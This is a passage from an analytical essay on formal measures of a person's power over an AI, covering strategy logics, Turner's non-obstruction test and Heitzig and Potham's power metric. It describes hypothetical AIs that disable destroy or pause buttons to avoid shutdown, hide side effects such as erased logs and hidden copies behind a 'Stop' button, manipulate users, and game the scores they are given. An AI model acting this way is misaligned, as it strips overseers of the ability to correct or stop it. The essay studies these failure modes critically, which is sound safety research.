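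The limit matters more if she has twelve presses. Suppose a lamp beside each unfamiliar button comes on once she has pressed it, and each new outcome replaces the last. She can follow a list that begins "if you know that you have your goal, wait; if you know that lamp 11 is on, press button 12; if you know that lamp 10 is on, press button 11", and continues down to "otherwise press button 1". Twelve of its conditions take two symbols each and the last takes one, so the strategy's size is 25. It doesn't count when k = 10, even though a person could describe it as "try each new button in turn" and follow it easily.

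Jamroga and colleagues also mention measuring size by the number of different terms in the conditions or by the longest condition. The search has size 13 by the first measure and size 2 by the second. The score therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as on k, and anyone using it for a real principal would have to test both the measure and k against what she can actually follow.

### How hard the checks are

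An AI that used such a measure would have to work out which strategies its principal has. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Δ₂ᵖ contains problems it could solve that quickly if it could also get instant answers to NP problems. PSPACE contains problems it can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

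| What the agent is like | Difficulty of checking what it can ensure |
|---|---|
| Sees everything (ATL) | P-complete |
| Sees only part, reacts to the present state | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Sees only part, remembers everything | Undecidable |
| Sees only part, natural strategies, fixed small k | From P to Δ₂ᵖ |
| Sees only part, natural strategies, any k | From Δ₂ᵖ to PSPACE |

Jamroga and Ågotnes give the first two results. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer correctly in every case. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) notes this result for agents with full memory. The last two rows come from Jamroga and colleagues and cover strategies both with and without memory. Limiting the principal to short strategies makes the measure more realistic and, if she remembers the past, turns an undecidable problem into a decidable one.

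*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) covers systems with random events. It shows that checking natural ability in the paper's basic logic is NP-complete if the agents' strategies are deterministic. If the agents may randomize, the paper's best method can need exponentially growing memory.

A problem in P can still be slow to solve in practice. For a fixed k, the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model, but also with the number of candidate strategies, which can be enormous. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies the search through these candidates as the main practical obstacle.

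### What a yes-or-no test rewards

The idealized measures score a panel of sixteen unlabelled buttons above a panel of fifteen labelled ones. Counting only the goals the principal knows how to reach reverses that ranking, because the labelled panel scores 15 and the unlabelled one scores 0. An AI maximizing this count would therefore write labels.

But it would write them in an odd way. Suppose the AI only has time either to label one of the twelve unfamiliar buttons or to sort all twelve into pairs. If it sorts them, it tells the principal which two outcomes each pair produces, but not which button produces which outcome.

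| | Goals she knows how to reach | Average chance with one press |
|---|---|---|
| New panel, nothing explained | 4 | 5/16 |
| One more button labelled | 5 | 6/16 |
| All twelve sorted into pairs | 4 | 10/16 |

The pairs would double her chance of getting what she wants, but they don't raise the AI's score because she still isn't certain of any new button. So the AI would label the one button instead. More generally, an AI scored this way gains nothing from an incomplete explanation, so it has no reason to start one it can't finish.

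The AI's score also doesn't fall if it removes options she doesn't understand. If it took away the twelve unfamiliar buttons, the count would stay at 4, although she might have learned to use them. The AI would give her a panel of seven labelled buttons rather than a panel of sixteen of which she understood six. Counting what she could ensure over a longer period helps, because "read the manual, then press the button it names" is itself a strategy, but someone then has to decide how long a manual she can be expected to read.

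Certainty is a demanding standard for real equipment. If a stop button has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the principal can't tell in advance whether it will, by this standard she doesn't know how to stop the AI, and that goal doesn't count toward her power. A designer could lower the standard to, say, a 95% chance of success. The AI would then gain from improving a button from 94% to 95%, but not from improving it further to 99.9%, and it would lose nothing by letting a 99.9% button deteriorate to 95%. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the threshold by using the success rates themselves.

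### Simple labels on complicated actions

All of these logics represent an action only by a name. Jamroga and Ågotnes acknowledge that their actions have no inner structure and that this won't suit every purpose. It works well enough for the safe, because typing a code is a very simple action, but an AI's actions can be much more complicated than their names suggest.

Suppose the panel has a button labelled "Stop" that halts the AI's program. The button also erases the log that the principal would need to find out what went wrong, and passes the unfinished work to a second copy of the program on another machine. If φ is "this program has stopped", she knows a strategy that guarantees φ, so the goal counts in full. The formula doesn't account for the log or the copy because they aren't part of φ. She has lost much of her ability to correct the AI, even though nobody has told her anything false.

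A limit on the size of strategies makes this worse, because size counts only the conditions. Suppose that to shut the system down by hand, the principal has to check the backups, look for copies and save the log before cutting the power, and that this procedure has size 40. If the limit k is 10, the procedure doesn't count. The AI can earn the credit by building one button that performs some version of the procedure, which reduces the size to 1 because the steps are now part of the action.

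Such a button might be what she needs in an emergency. Drivers can stop their cars without understanding the brakes, and a measure of their power should count this ability. But the score is the same whether the button saves the log or erases it.

Including the side effects in the goals could fix this, by making "stopped with the log intact and no copies running" a different goal from "stopped", but it brings back the problem of partial explanation. With ten side effects that may or may not happen, each of the sixteen outcomes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, so the panel has 16,384 possible goals. The principal gets credit for a version only if she knows how all ten side effects will turn out. If a button's label covers only nine of them, she gets no credit for it. Keeping the broad goals alongside the detailed ones would restore some credit, but how much would depend on how many of each the designer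 included.

The list also contains only the side effects the designer thought of. As with the penalty for "deception" that Soares and colleagues rejected, an AI scored on listed side effects has a reason to look for buttons whose complications are not on the list.

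## Turner's proposals: what this person would achieve

The logics of ability count a goal as within a principal's power only if she is certain to reach it. A measure that starts from a model of how she behaves can use her actual success rate instead. Alexander Turner, whose POWER formula averages the results of a perfect chooser, made two proposals of this kind in 2020. One measures a person's power by what that person would achieve. The other uses a similar model to test whether switching on an AI would leave her worse off.

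### Options that nobody would find

Turner made the first proposal in *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a short talk from June 2020 published under his online name, TurnTrout. He asked his listeners to imagine facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Turner thought that average optimal value would probably still be high in this position, even though most people would say that someone in it has very little power. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some series of twitches that would incapacitate any soldier who saw it. For almost any goal, the optimal policy would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal.

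His remedy is to treat the person as an algorithm A, which takes a history of observations h and a goal R and returns a policy. Her power is how well those policies do on average over many goals. The talk contains no formula, but the change from POWER is easy to write down if we leave out the scaling terms:

perfect principal: E_R[max over π of V_R(π, h)],

this person: E_R[V_R(A(h, R), h)],

where V_R(π, h) is the reward that policy π can expect to collect for goal R after history h. No goal would lead an ordinary person to produce the twitches, so they add nothing to the second score. In Turner's words, they are not "cognitively accessible".

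Turner used the same phrase a year later to limit the policies in his policy-modification score, but that limit still allows pressing an unfamiliar button. In the talk's score, the ninth button counts only as often as the person would press it when she wanted its effect.

Commenters on the talk disagree about whether the twitches exist. One cites epilepsy as a reason to expect that a sight alone could disable a brain, and another finds this plausible but hesitates to call it probable. The argument doesn't depend on whether the twitches exist, because the robber wouldn't find the code to the safe even though there certainly is one.

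Turner also thought the proposal would help with a puzzle about determinism. If everyone will only ever take one course of action, it is hard to see what it means to have other options. But we can still ask how well an algorithm would do if we gave it a different goal.

For the panel example, the new score gives

old panel: (6 × 1 + 10 × 0)/16 = 6/16,

new panel: (4 × 1 + 12 × 1/12)/16 = 5/16.

With a single press, she scores the same as an optimal principal who knew only what she knows, but their scores differ when she has more presses. If she can undo mistakes and press twelve times, an optimal principal is sure to succeed, but a person who forgets which buttons she has tried, and presses at random each time, finds the right one only about 65% of the time. Her average over all sixteen goals is then about 74%, compared with 100% for the optimal principal. An AI scored on what she would achieve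 therefore raises its score by putting a lamp beside each button she has already pressed.

It also gains by asking for confirmation if she often presses the wrong button, and by giving partial explanations, such as sorting the unfamiliar buttons into pairs. The score can also represent false beliefs, because when the hotel's pipes are crossed, the model has the guest turn the tap she would really turn.

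### What the algorithm leaves open

All of this depends on A, and Turner's listeners asked where it would come from. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many agents aren't obviously functions of a goal. A program that has learned to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its network, but there is no place to insert a different one. Turner agreed that this would be a serious problem for implementing the measure. He thought splitting a person into an algorithm and a goal was a useful abstraction, even if it isn't literally true of her.

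Ben Pace thought a lot depended on "attainability", and he had no good way to say which solutions a human could find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history, or making it stop searching after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Neither limit singles out the twelve unfamiliar buttons, which are hard for the principal because nobody has told her what they do. A longer search through what she already knows wouldn't help.

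Oliver Habryka asked which probability distribution over goals the average should use, since someone could choose one full of strange goals that are best served by being unable to do anything. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states he would use the distribution that assumes least about the rewards. In the panel example, the choice of distribution can determine whether her average rises or falls. Moving to the new panel raises her chance by 1/12 for each of the ten new outcomes and lowers it by 11/12 for each of the two that she no longer recognizes. Her average rises if the ten new goals are together more than eleven times as likely as the two old ones. With equal weights they are only five times as likely, so her average falls.

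Rob Miles asked how a person's power could ever change. If someone locked in a box has thought of a good plan for getting out, she seems to already have the power she would gain by escaping. Turner called this the big issue with optimal value, since an agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect its own prospects to improve on average. He thought a limited agent was easier to describe. If the person in the box can't find a way out and someone unexpectedly opens it, her power rises then. The measure still needs a time limit, because a principal who will read the manual next week has more power measured over a month than over a day.

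One comment considers a different use, in which an AI limits its own power by penalizing actions that would let it achieve many goals. If the AI predicts what it would do, the prediction and the penalty depend on each other. Scoring what the principal would achieve avoids only part of this circularity. Her achievements depend on how the AI will respond to her, so the AI still has to predict its own later behaviour.

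### Non-obstruction

Later in 2020 Turner proposed a test for whether an AI gets in people's way, which he called non-obstruction. It uses a function pol that gives, for each goal P, the plan the person would follow if P were her goal. This is a goal-conditioned policy, and it reflects her abilities as well as her aims. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

for every P in S: V_P(pol(P) | on) ≥ V_P(pol(P) | off).

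The left side is what she can expect to achieve for P if she switches the AI on and follows her plan, given how the AI will behave. The right side is what she can expect if she leaves it off.

The test doesn't average over goals, so it needs a set of goals but no distribution over them. If an AI passes, her average attainment doesn't fall under any weighting of the goals in S. If it fails on even one goal, her average falls under some weighting.

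Turner illustrated the idea with a small game. With the AI off, a person can choose between donuts and dogs. With the AI on, it chooses the outcome, and it can also choose pancakes, which she can't get by herself. Whatever it picks, it obstructs her for some goal she might have. If it picks pancakes and she likes dogs best, she would have done better with the AI off. The same is true if it picks dogs and she prefers donuts. The AI follows a single policy and can't see her goal, so it can't adjust the outcome to suit her. But her own actions depend on her goal, so the AI can serve many possible goals by leaving her some control over what happens after she switches it on.

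For Turner, this is the main reason to want corrigibility, by which he meant that the AI lets people change its policy and doesn't manipulate them. She can then correct the AI whenever it starts to damage her goal, whatever that goal is. But corrigibility and non-obstruction don't guarantee each other. An AI might accept every correction and still act so fast that the correction comes too late. Another might hide, replace the small amount of energy it had used and later destroy itself. It would obstruct almost nobody, even though nobody could correct it.

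Carey and Everitt (2023) examined the connection formally in *Human Control*, using the choice of whether to shut an AI down. They call an AI obedient if it always shuts down when the human requests it. A human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever she should expect it to give a better result, given what she can observe. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in her goal and behaviour that leaves her vigilance intact. The definition includes the change in behaviour because a person who wanted something else would also act differently.

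One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still works out what she values, so it shuts down whenever it should, and nothing is wrong with it by the standard of her actual goal. But if she had only wanted to be obeyed, she would have got −1 from leaving it on and 0 from shutting it down. The chatbot therefore fails non-obstruction, which also covers goals she doesn't have.

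### The panel with the AI on and off

We can apply the test to the panel by assuming that the old panel works without the AI. The principal then has the old panel when the AI is off and the new panel instead when it is on, and she gets one press.

| Goal | AI off | AI on | AI on, ideal principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four outcomes she still recognizes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the two she no longer recognizes | 1 | 1/12 | 1 |
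| Each of the ten new outcomes | 0 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Average over all sixteen | 6/16 | 5/16 | 16/16 |

The AI obstructs her on two goals. It would pass the test for every goal if pol described an ideal principal who knew the wiring. Turner made the same point with the example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, which would hardly obstruct people clever enough to stop it.

If one of those two goals is to shut the AI down, she presses the right button one time in twelve. The AI obeys every shutdown request it receives, but in Carey and Everitt's terms it fails to ensure vigilance, because she requests something else the other eleven times she needs a shutdown.

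### Which goals count

The AI passes the test for fourteen of the sixteen goals. A designer who left the other two out of S would approve the new panel, and the test gives no reason to include them.

Including every conceivable goal doesn't work either. Any irreversible action puts some goal out of reach, and every AI obstructs a person who wants no AI ever to be switched on. Turner sets such goals aside as silly, but this has to be done carefully because similar goals are central to corrigibility. One example is the goal that no AI is running after Friday, which is certain to be achieved if the AI is off. When the AI is on, it can match that only if she can reliably stop it by Friday or it stops by itself. If S includes this goal, the AI needs a working off-switch that she can find to pass the test, but if S leaves the goal out, the AI may pass without any off-switch.

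Turner was willing to leave out other goals for moral reasons. He said that people would probably still call an AI corrigible if it let them correct it only when it knew they didn't want to maximize torture. A designer could exclude such goals from S, but would then have to decide which goals are bad enough to leave out.

### What "off" means

The verdict on the panel also depends on when the comparison starts:

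| Meaning of "off" | What she has with the AI off | Goals on which the AI obstructs her |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never ran | The old panel | 2 |
| The AI replaced the panel, then stopped, and the new panel still works | The new panel | 0 |
| The AI replaced the panel, then stopped, and the new panel stopped with it | No working panel | 0 |

The AI passes easily in the last row, even though that row is the worst of the three for her. Carey and Everitt find this loophole in their own version of the test, which compares the result with the AI to the result of shutting it down after it has already acted. An AI can pass by making itself so indispensable that any shutdown would be a disaster. They therefore add a separate requirement called caution, under which shutting the AI down must leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, a level set in advance. If we set that level at what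 the old panel gave her, the AI in the last row fails.

Turner had met a similar problem in earlier research on attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an AI for changing its own ability to reach other goals, compared with doing nothing. Filan asked him about it in a 2021 interview, using an example from other researchers. A robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the method resets the comparison at each step, then once the door is open, doing nothing lets the vase break, so the method penalizes the robot for saving it. Turner had no clean solution. Starting the comparison before the robot's first action avoids this, but it can give an AI a reason to undo good results. As Filan put it, nobody wants an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have. Non-obstruction doesn't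 have this second problem, because only losses violate it.

Non-obstruction works best when the comparison is with a world in which the AI never ran, but someone has to describe that world. If another AI would soon have destroyed everything, an AI that kills everyone first may count as non-obstructive. If people would have switched on a near-identical AI instead, the two sides of the comparison are almost equal whatever the AI does. Turner proposed interpreting "off" reasonably, as what people would achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. This excludes these cases, but it relies on the modeller's judgement of what is reasonable.

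### Losses forbidden, gains optional

An AI that does nothing passes the test, because "on" and "off" are then the same. The panel shows what else passes:

| What the AI does | Average attainment with one press | Goals on which it obstructs her |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the old panel alone | 6/16 | 0 |
| Installs the new panel and labels only the two buttons she lost | 7/16 | 0 |
| Installs the new panel and sorts the twelve unfamiliar buttons into pairs | 10/16 | 2 |
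| Installs fifteen labelled buttons, leaving out one of the original six outcomes | 15/16 | 1 |
| Installs the new panel and labels everything | 16/16 | 0 |

The first, second and last of these are equally acceptable under the test. The fifteen labelled buttons fail it, although most people who didn't know what they would want next year would prefer them to the old panel.

One critic argued that this veto could do real damage. Suppose that without the AI people would rush into a narrow plan that serves one goal very well and the others badly. An AI that persuaded them to stop and think would help with nearly every goal but slightly delay that one, so it would fail the test. Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a small tolerance, such as requiring the AI to preserve at least 98% of what people could have achieved for each goal. That would permit the delay and a confirmation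 message that reduces what people can achieve by 1%, but not the fifteen-button panel, which takes one goal from certain to impossible.

A high score on either proposal also does not mean that she is in control. An AI that worked out her goal and achieved it would score well on the average and pass the test, even if she had no way to stop it. Turner accepted this in theory, since a person with a fixed goal loses nothing she cares about if the AI achieves it. In practice he still wanted an AI that people could correct, because it is hard to know in advance that an AI will be so helpful.

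Turner offered non-obstruction as a way to think about why corrigibility is valuable, not as a rule for an AI to follow, and he didn't expect anyone to be able to write down pol for a real person. Someone who used it as a rule would have to add an objective, and the AI's behavior would depend heavily on which one they chose. An AI that maximized channel capacity without obstructing her would label the two buttons she had lost and then keep adding outcomes she couldn't find. If it maximized her average attainment instead, it would label all sixteen buttons.

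## Heitzig and Potham's measure: how many goals a fallible person can reach

Heitzig and Potham supply a formula for Turner's idea of scoring a person's power by what she would achieve. They take the model of her behaviour as given, derive most of the measure from axioms, and work out what an AI would do if it tried to raise the score. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presented an earlier version, with a more specific model of the person and a small experiment. Potham also co-wrote the paper that made corrigibility an AI's single target, which raises the question of whether an AI that tried to raise this score would be the kind that paper describes.

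### The chance of reaching one goal

The measure starts from a goal-conditioned policy for the person and a policy for the AI, which can't depend on her goal. Given both, her discounted attainment probability C for a goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if g holds in s,

C(s, g) = 0 if g does not hold in s and s is a final state,

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. Suppose she is certain to reach a goal in three steps. With γ = 0.99, C is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If those steps work only half the time and she gets no second chance, C is about 0.49.

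One axiom behind this formula is that C may depend only on how likely each course of events is, so it doesn't matter whether she does the work herself or the AI does it when she nods. Another is that C stays below 1 until she reaches the goal, because the goal may stop mattering in the meantime. The axioms leave some freedom in how to combine the chances, and Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the simplest formula pragmatic.

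To calculate C, the AI has to predict its own later behaviour, which was also a difficulty for Turner's proposal. Heitzig and Potham avoid this circularity by assuming a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, so the AI can start from the final states and work backwards. If the world can return to an earlier state, there may be no single answer. In one example from the 2025 version, with one person and two states, the equations have three solutions, in which she chooses the better action about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. If she will seldom choose well later, choosing well now is worth less to her, so she does it less reliably.

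The formula counts a goal as attained the first time it holds. If the goal is "the AI is off", a principal attains it by switching the AI off for one second, even if the AI then restarts itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, point out that a goal such as never entering a room concerns a whole course of events, so it fits the formula only if each state also records the events that led to it. A designer who wants the goal to be "the AI is off and stays off" would also need states that record this history.

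### Adding up the goals

Her individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g,

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If she can reach k goals with certainty and no others, I is log₂ k bits. In general, 2 to the power I is an effective number of goals.

Each part of the formula comes from an axiom:

- Neutrality: only the list of chances matters, not which goal each chance belongs to.
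- Independence: goals whose chances are the same in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. With the requirement that raising any chance raises the score, this produces a sum with one term per goal.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal she can't reach changes nothing, so a chance of zero contributes zero.
- Reliability preference: moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases her power. Each term must therefore rise more and more steeply with C.
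- Delay invariance: multiplying all her chances by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher. This makes each term a power of C, and the preference for reliability makes the exponent greater than 1.
- Additivity: her power in two unconnected situations is the sum of her power in each, which is why the formula has a logarithm.

The preference for reliability breaks the tie between certainty of one goal out of two and a 50% chance of each, in favor of certainty. With ζ = 2, the first has an effective number of 1 and the second has 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Heitzig and Potham defend the axiom with a different case, in which choosing between two certain outcomes is plainly better than choosing between two coin tosses.

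The axiom is less attractive when the less attainable goal is important. Suppose a stop button works 60% of the time and a light switch 80%. If the AI makes the switch perfectly reliable but reduces the stop button to 40%, the sum of squares rises from 1.00 to 1.16, so her measured power goes up. Neutrality also means that an AI could replace a working stop button with an equally reliable button that plays music without changing the score. Heitzig and Potham mention weighting the sum by how likely each goal is, but that would not protect a stop button the AI expects her not to want.

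For the panel example, leaving out discounting and any goal she has already attained, the measure with ζ = 2 gives

old panel: log₂(6 × 1²) = 2.58 bits,

new panel: log₂(4 × 1² + 12 × (1/12)²) = log₂ 4.08 = 2.03 bits.

The AI has reduced her power by more than half a bit. Her twelve guesses together count for only one twelfth of a goal. With ζ = 1 they would count for a whole goal, and the new panel would score log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, which is her average chance in another form. As ζ grows, the guesses count for less, and the score approaches the 2 bits she would get if only the goals she knows how to reach counted. Raising ζ therefore moves the measure from Turner's average towards the logicians' count.

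With ζ = 2, partial explanations also raise the score. Sorting the twelve unfamiliar buttons into pairs raises it to log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, whereas labelling one of them raises it only to 2.35. Labelling one button raises the score more once ζ exceeds about 3.6. With ζ = 2, fifteen labelled buttons score 3.91 bits and sixteen unlabelled ones score −4, so the measure correctly ranks the labelled panel higher, which the idealized measures fail to do.

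Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 mainly by symmetry. If each of k outcomes has probability 1/k whatever the person does, they regard her as powerless and nature as all-powerful. Her score is then −log₂ k, the negative of the score of a person who controls everything. They also note that some related formulas are simpler when ζ is 2, but neither reason concerns how much a mistake harms a principal.

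### Why the link with channel capacity breaks

Channel capacity and individual power are both measured in bits, and Proposition 3 of the 2026 paper connects them. It concerns a person who makes one choice, with each outcome as a separate goal. She always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome she wants. If ζ = 1, her individual power is then at least as large as her channel capacity. For larger ζ it is at least

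max over p(a) of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) · H(S | A)],

which is channel capacity with a penalty for unpredictable results. (Here I(A; S) is mutual information, not individual power.)

If every button has a fixed outcome and she knows all the outcomes, the two measures are equal, as they are on the old panel. If a tap gives the expected temperature only nine times in ten, a perfect chooser has log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits of individual power with ζ = 1, but 0.53 bits of capacity.

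The inequality can fail once she makes mistakes or doesn't know what her actions do. Individual power falls because it depends on the choices she would actually make, while channel capacity doesn't change. On the new panel, her individual power with ζ = 1 is 2.32 bits and her capacity is 4 bits. In the more extreme case of the hotel guest, crossing the pipes leaves her capacity at 1 bit but lowers her individual power with ζ = 2 from 0.70 bits to −5.64 bits.

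A weaker connection holds for fallible people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if no course of events satisfies two goals at once, a high enough score for individual power guarantees some minimum capacity, however the person chooses. For example, if she has two goals and a 90% chance of reaching each, her capacity is at least 0.53 bits. A high capacity does not guarantee any minimum score for individual power, as the board of seven switches shows.

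Even for a perfect chooser, the two measures often rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and gave a rational person eight actions and five possible outcomes in every state. They ranked each environment's states by capacity, and again by a quantity that rises and falls with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their set-up made similar rankings more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal.

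### Other people and later times

Heitzig and Potham combine several people's scores with a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power. With its main parameter set to 1, no gain to one person can make up for reducing another person's power from 1 bit (a single yes-or-no choice) to 0. They treat goals the opposite way, since shifting probability to the more attainable goal raises the score. A second formula, which covers the future, discounts later power and penalizes both periods of low power and uncertainty about how much power people will have. For a single principal at a single moment, both formulas rank situations exactly as the measure I does.

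The AI then chooses actions that lead to higher long-term scores more often, but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximization because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized the score might seriously damage those aspects.

### How many options to offer

An AI that maximized channel capacity would keep adding buttons. Proposition 7 shows where Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop. Suppose it can offer any number k of buttons, each with its own outcome, to a Boltzmann-rational person who knows what they all do but sometimes presses the wrong one. Then

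C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1) and I = log₂(k · C^ζ).

Each extra button adds a goal and lowers her chance of reaching all the others. The score is highest at

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 buttons:

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits |
| 91 | 18% | 1.60 bits |

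The AI would choose the panel on which she presses the wrong button almost half the time. It would also be indifferent between a four-button panel that she uses well and a 91-button panel on which she usually presses the wrong button.

Being more careful wouldn't make her much more likely to succeed, because at the best menu size her chance of success is close to 1 − 1/ζ unless β is very small. With ζ = 2, the AI responds to a more reliable principal by adding options until she again fails about half the time. If β is 5, she would press the right button 98% of the time when given four, but the AI would give her about 147, and she would succeed only 50% of the time.

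This may be reasonable if the buttons choose music and she can press again. But for an overseer, one of the nineteen buttons might stop the AI and another might erase its logs. Moving from four buttons to nineteen cuts her chance of stopping the AI when she wants to from 87% to 53%. Whenever she wants to do anything other than erase the logs, she has about a 1 in 38 chance of erasing them by accident. The score counts both kinds of failure only as missed goals.

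A larger ζ would make the AI more cautious. With ζ = 10 and β = 3, it would offer two buttons, and she would be right 95% of the time. But the same ζ applies to every goal, so a designer who chose it to suit the stop button would also get an AI that offers only two songs. Heitzig and Potham have a good answer to the endless growth of options under channel capacity, but they have not shown that the number of options their measure leads to suits someone whose mistakes have serious consequences.

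### Asking for confirmation

The idealized measures give an AI no reason to check whether its principal meant what she ordered. In Proposition 8, she wants the AI to do one of two tasks, A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time the AI asks. The AI decides how many times, k, she must give the same order before it acts. If her answers disagree, they start again. Her discounted chance of getting the task she wants is

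C = γ^k · (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k · q), where q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k

is the chance that a round ends in disagreement. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, this gives

| Times she must give the order | C | Chance that the AI ends up doing the wrong task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% |

The AI therefore asks for one confirmation. With the same figures, the 2025 version gave k = 3, which means two confirmations, because its formula left out the delay in the first round of questions.

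The best number of confirmations first rises with her error rate and then falls, because someone who errs very often will also fail to confirm correct orders. With γ = 0.99, the best number is two at an error rate of 30% and zero at 49%. It is also zero at 1%, even if the task is irreversible. The calculation weighs her chance of success against delay, but doesn't include how bad the wrong task would be.

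These figures assume an AI that cares only about her current power. If it also values her later power, it asks more often, because carrying out an irreversible order ends her chance to choose differently. Heitzig and Potham say it would still obey eventually, since a choice that never takes effect isn't worth much. The extra asking is a milder form of the problem with Du and colleagues' hovering copilot.

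### Making binding commitments

The measure also gives an AI a reason to tell people how it will respond to them. Proposition 9 assumes that the AI can bind itself in advance to any fixed policy, and that the person chooses perfectly given her beliefs but thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out. The AI can then do no better than to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway, and it usually gains by doing so because she can plan around its behaviour.

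The 2025 version works through a case with two tasks, A and B, and two unlabelled buttons. If the AI commits to doing A when a reliable principal presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she can get either task and scores close to 1 bit. If the AI plans the same responses but keeps them secret, she can only guess, and with ζ = 2 she scores −1 bit. This is lower than the 0 she would score if the AI ignored the buttons and always did A.

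Suppose she understands the commitment but still presses the wrong button fairly often. Two goals that she reaches with chance c each score 2c² together, and one certain goal scores 1. So if she is right less than about 71% of the time, the AI raises her measured power by taking the choice away and always doing A. Heitzig and Potham note that the AI commits only if it considers her rational enough to benefit. But an overseer who is confused about what an AI is doing may be someone who especially should keep the choice.

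In the 2025 version, the modelled person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to get the AI to make commitments, not because people think that way. So the AI calculates the measure for someone more suspicious than its actual principal. The 2026 paper drops the assumption and accepts any goal-conditioned policy for the person. This makes the measure more general, but someone else has to supply a realistic policy.

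When the AI has only a few buttons to label, it can't give every goal its own policy. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it sort her possible goals into groups and give each button the policy that best serves one group. In the panel example, an AI limited to six buttons might use them for six compromises instead of six exact outcomes. Whether that would help her depends on how well each compromise serves the goals in its group.

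### The pause button and the destroy button

Proposition 10 concerns an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. While the AI is running, its help gives the principal y bits of power over everything else she might want. When it is paused or destroyed, she has only x bits. Each working button adds one bit, because she can choose whether to use it. At each step, the AI assigns probability p to her pausing it and q to her destroying it.

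She loses y − x bits while the AI is paused. If it is destroyed, she loses them permanently, along with the bits from the buttons themselves. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI will disable the destroy button for most values, and will leave the pause button working unless p, q or y − x is too large. In their simulation with y = 100 and x = 90, it permits pausing if p is below about 1 in 11.

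That last figure is doubtful. The proof gives her power in bits but then applies a formula that suits power counted in goals, which is how the 2025 version of the example counted it. Ten extra goals on top of 90 are a modest gain, but ten extra bits multiply the effective number of goals by about 1,000. If we use bits throughout, with the AI's discount factor at 0.99 and the remaining exponents multiplying to 1, the AI permits pausing only if

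p < 1/(0.99 · (2^d − 1)), where d = y − x.

The corresponding limits for both buttons are as follows, where the last column assumes that she never pauses it:

| What the AI's help is worth | It disables the pause button if she would pause it more than | It disables the destroy button if she would destroy it more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Never disables it | 1 step in 600 |
| 2 bits | 1 step in 3 | 1 step in 1,400 |
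| 10 bits | 1 step in 1,000 | 1 step in 400,000 |

The general conclusion still holds, but permission to pause is much more fragile than the paper's figure suggests. Even an AI whose help is worth nothing would disable the destroy button if it expected her to press it more than about once in 200 steps, because once she had destroyed the AI, she could no longer choose whether to pause it.

This is hard to call corrigibility by either Soares and colleagues' list or Potham and Harms's single aim. The AI in Proposition 10 keeps a button working only if it expects her to use it rarely enough. If it thinks she is likely to switch it off, it has more reason to stop her.

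Heitzig and Potham observe, however, that the AI refuses destruction or a pause only when refusing increases people's power overall, and they leave open whether that is undesirable. A working pause button also gives an overseer most of what she needs in an emergency. Engineers could presumably dismantle a paused machine even if its destroy button didn't work, although the model doesn't include this possibility.

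But the model leaves out the main reason for stopping an AI, which is that it is doing harm. It assumes that the principal always has more power with the AI running, so pressing either button is always a mistake by the score's standard, except that it satisfies her wish to press it. If the AI knew that its activity was reducing her power by more than one bit, it would leave the destroy button working however likely she was to press it. But it would disable the button if it wrongly believed that it was helping, which is when she needs the button most.

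Heitzig and Potham mention using the score as a limit on an AI with some other objective, forbidding it to reduce people's long-term power below its present level. They warn that such a rule can be impossible to satisfy, as this example shows. If both buttons work, the AI would have no permitted action, because disabling one reduces her power immediately and leaving them alone risks her pressing one and reducing it later.

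### Doubtful incentives

Heitzig and Potham themselves list possibly undesirable effects, including refusing to be paused or destroyed, shifting power from one person or time to another, misleading people about one another, and gaining power faster than people do.

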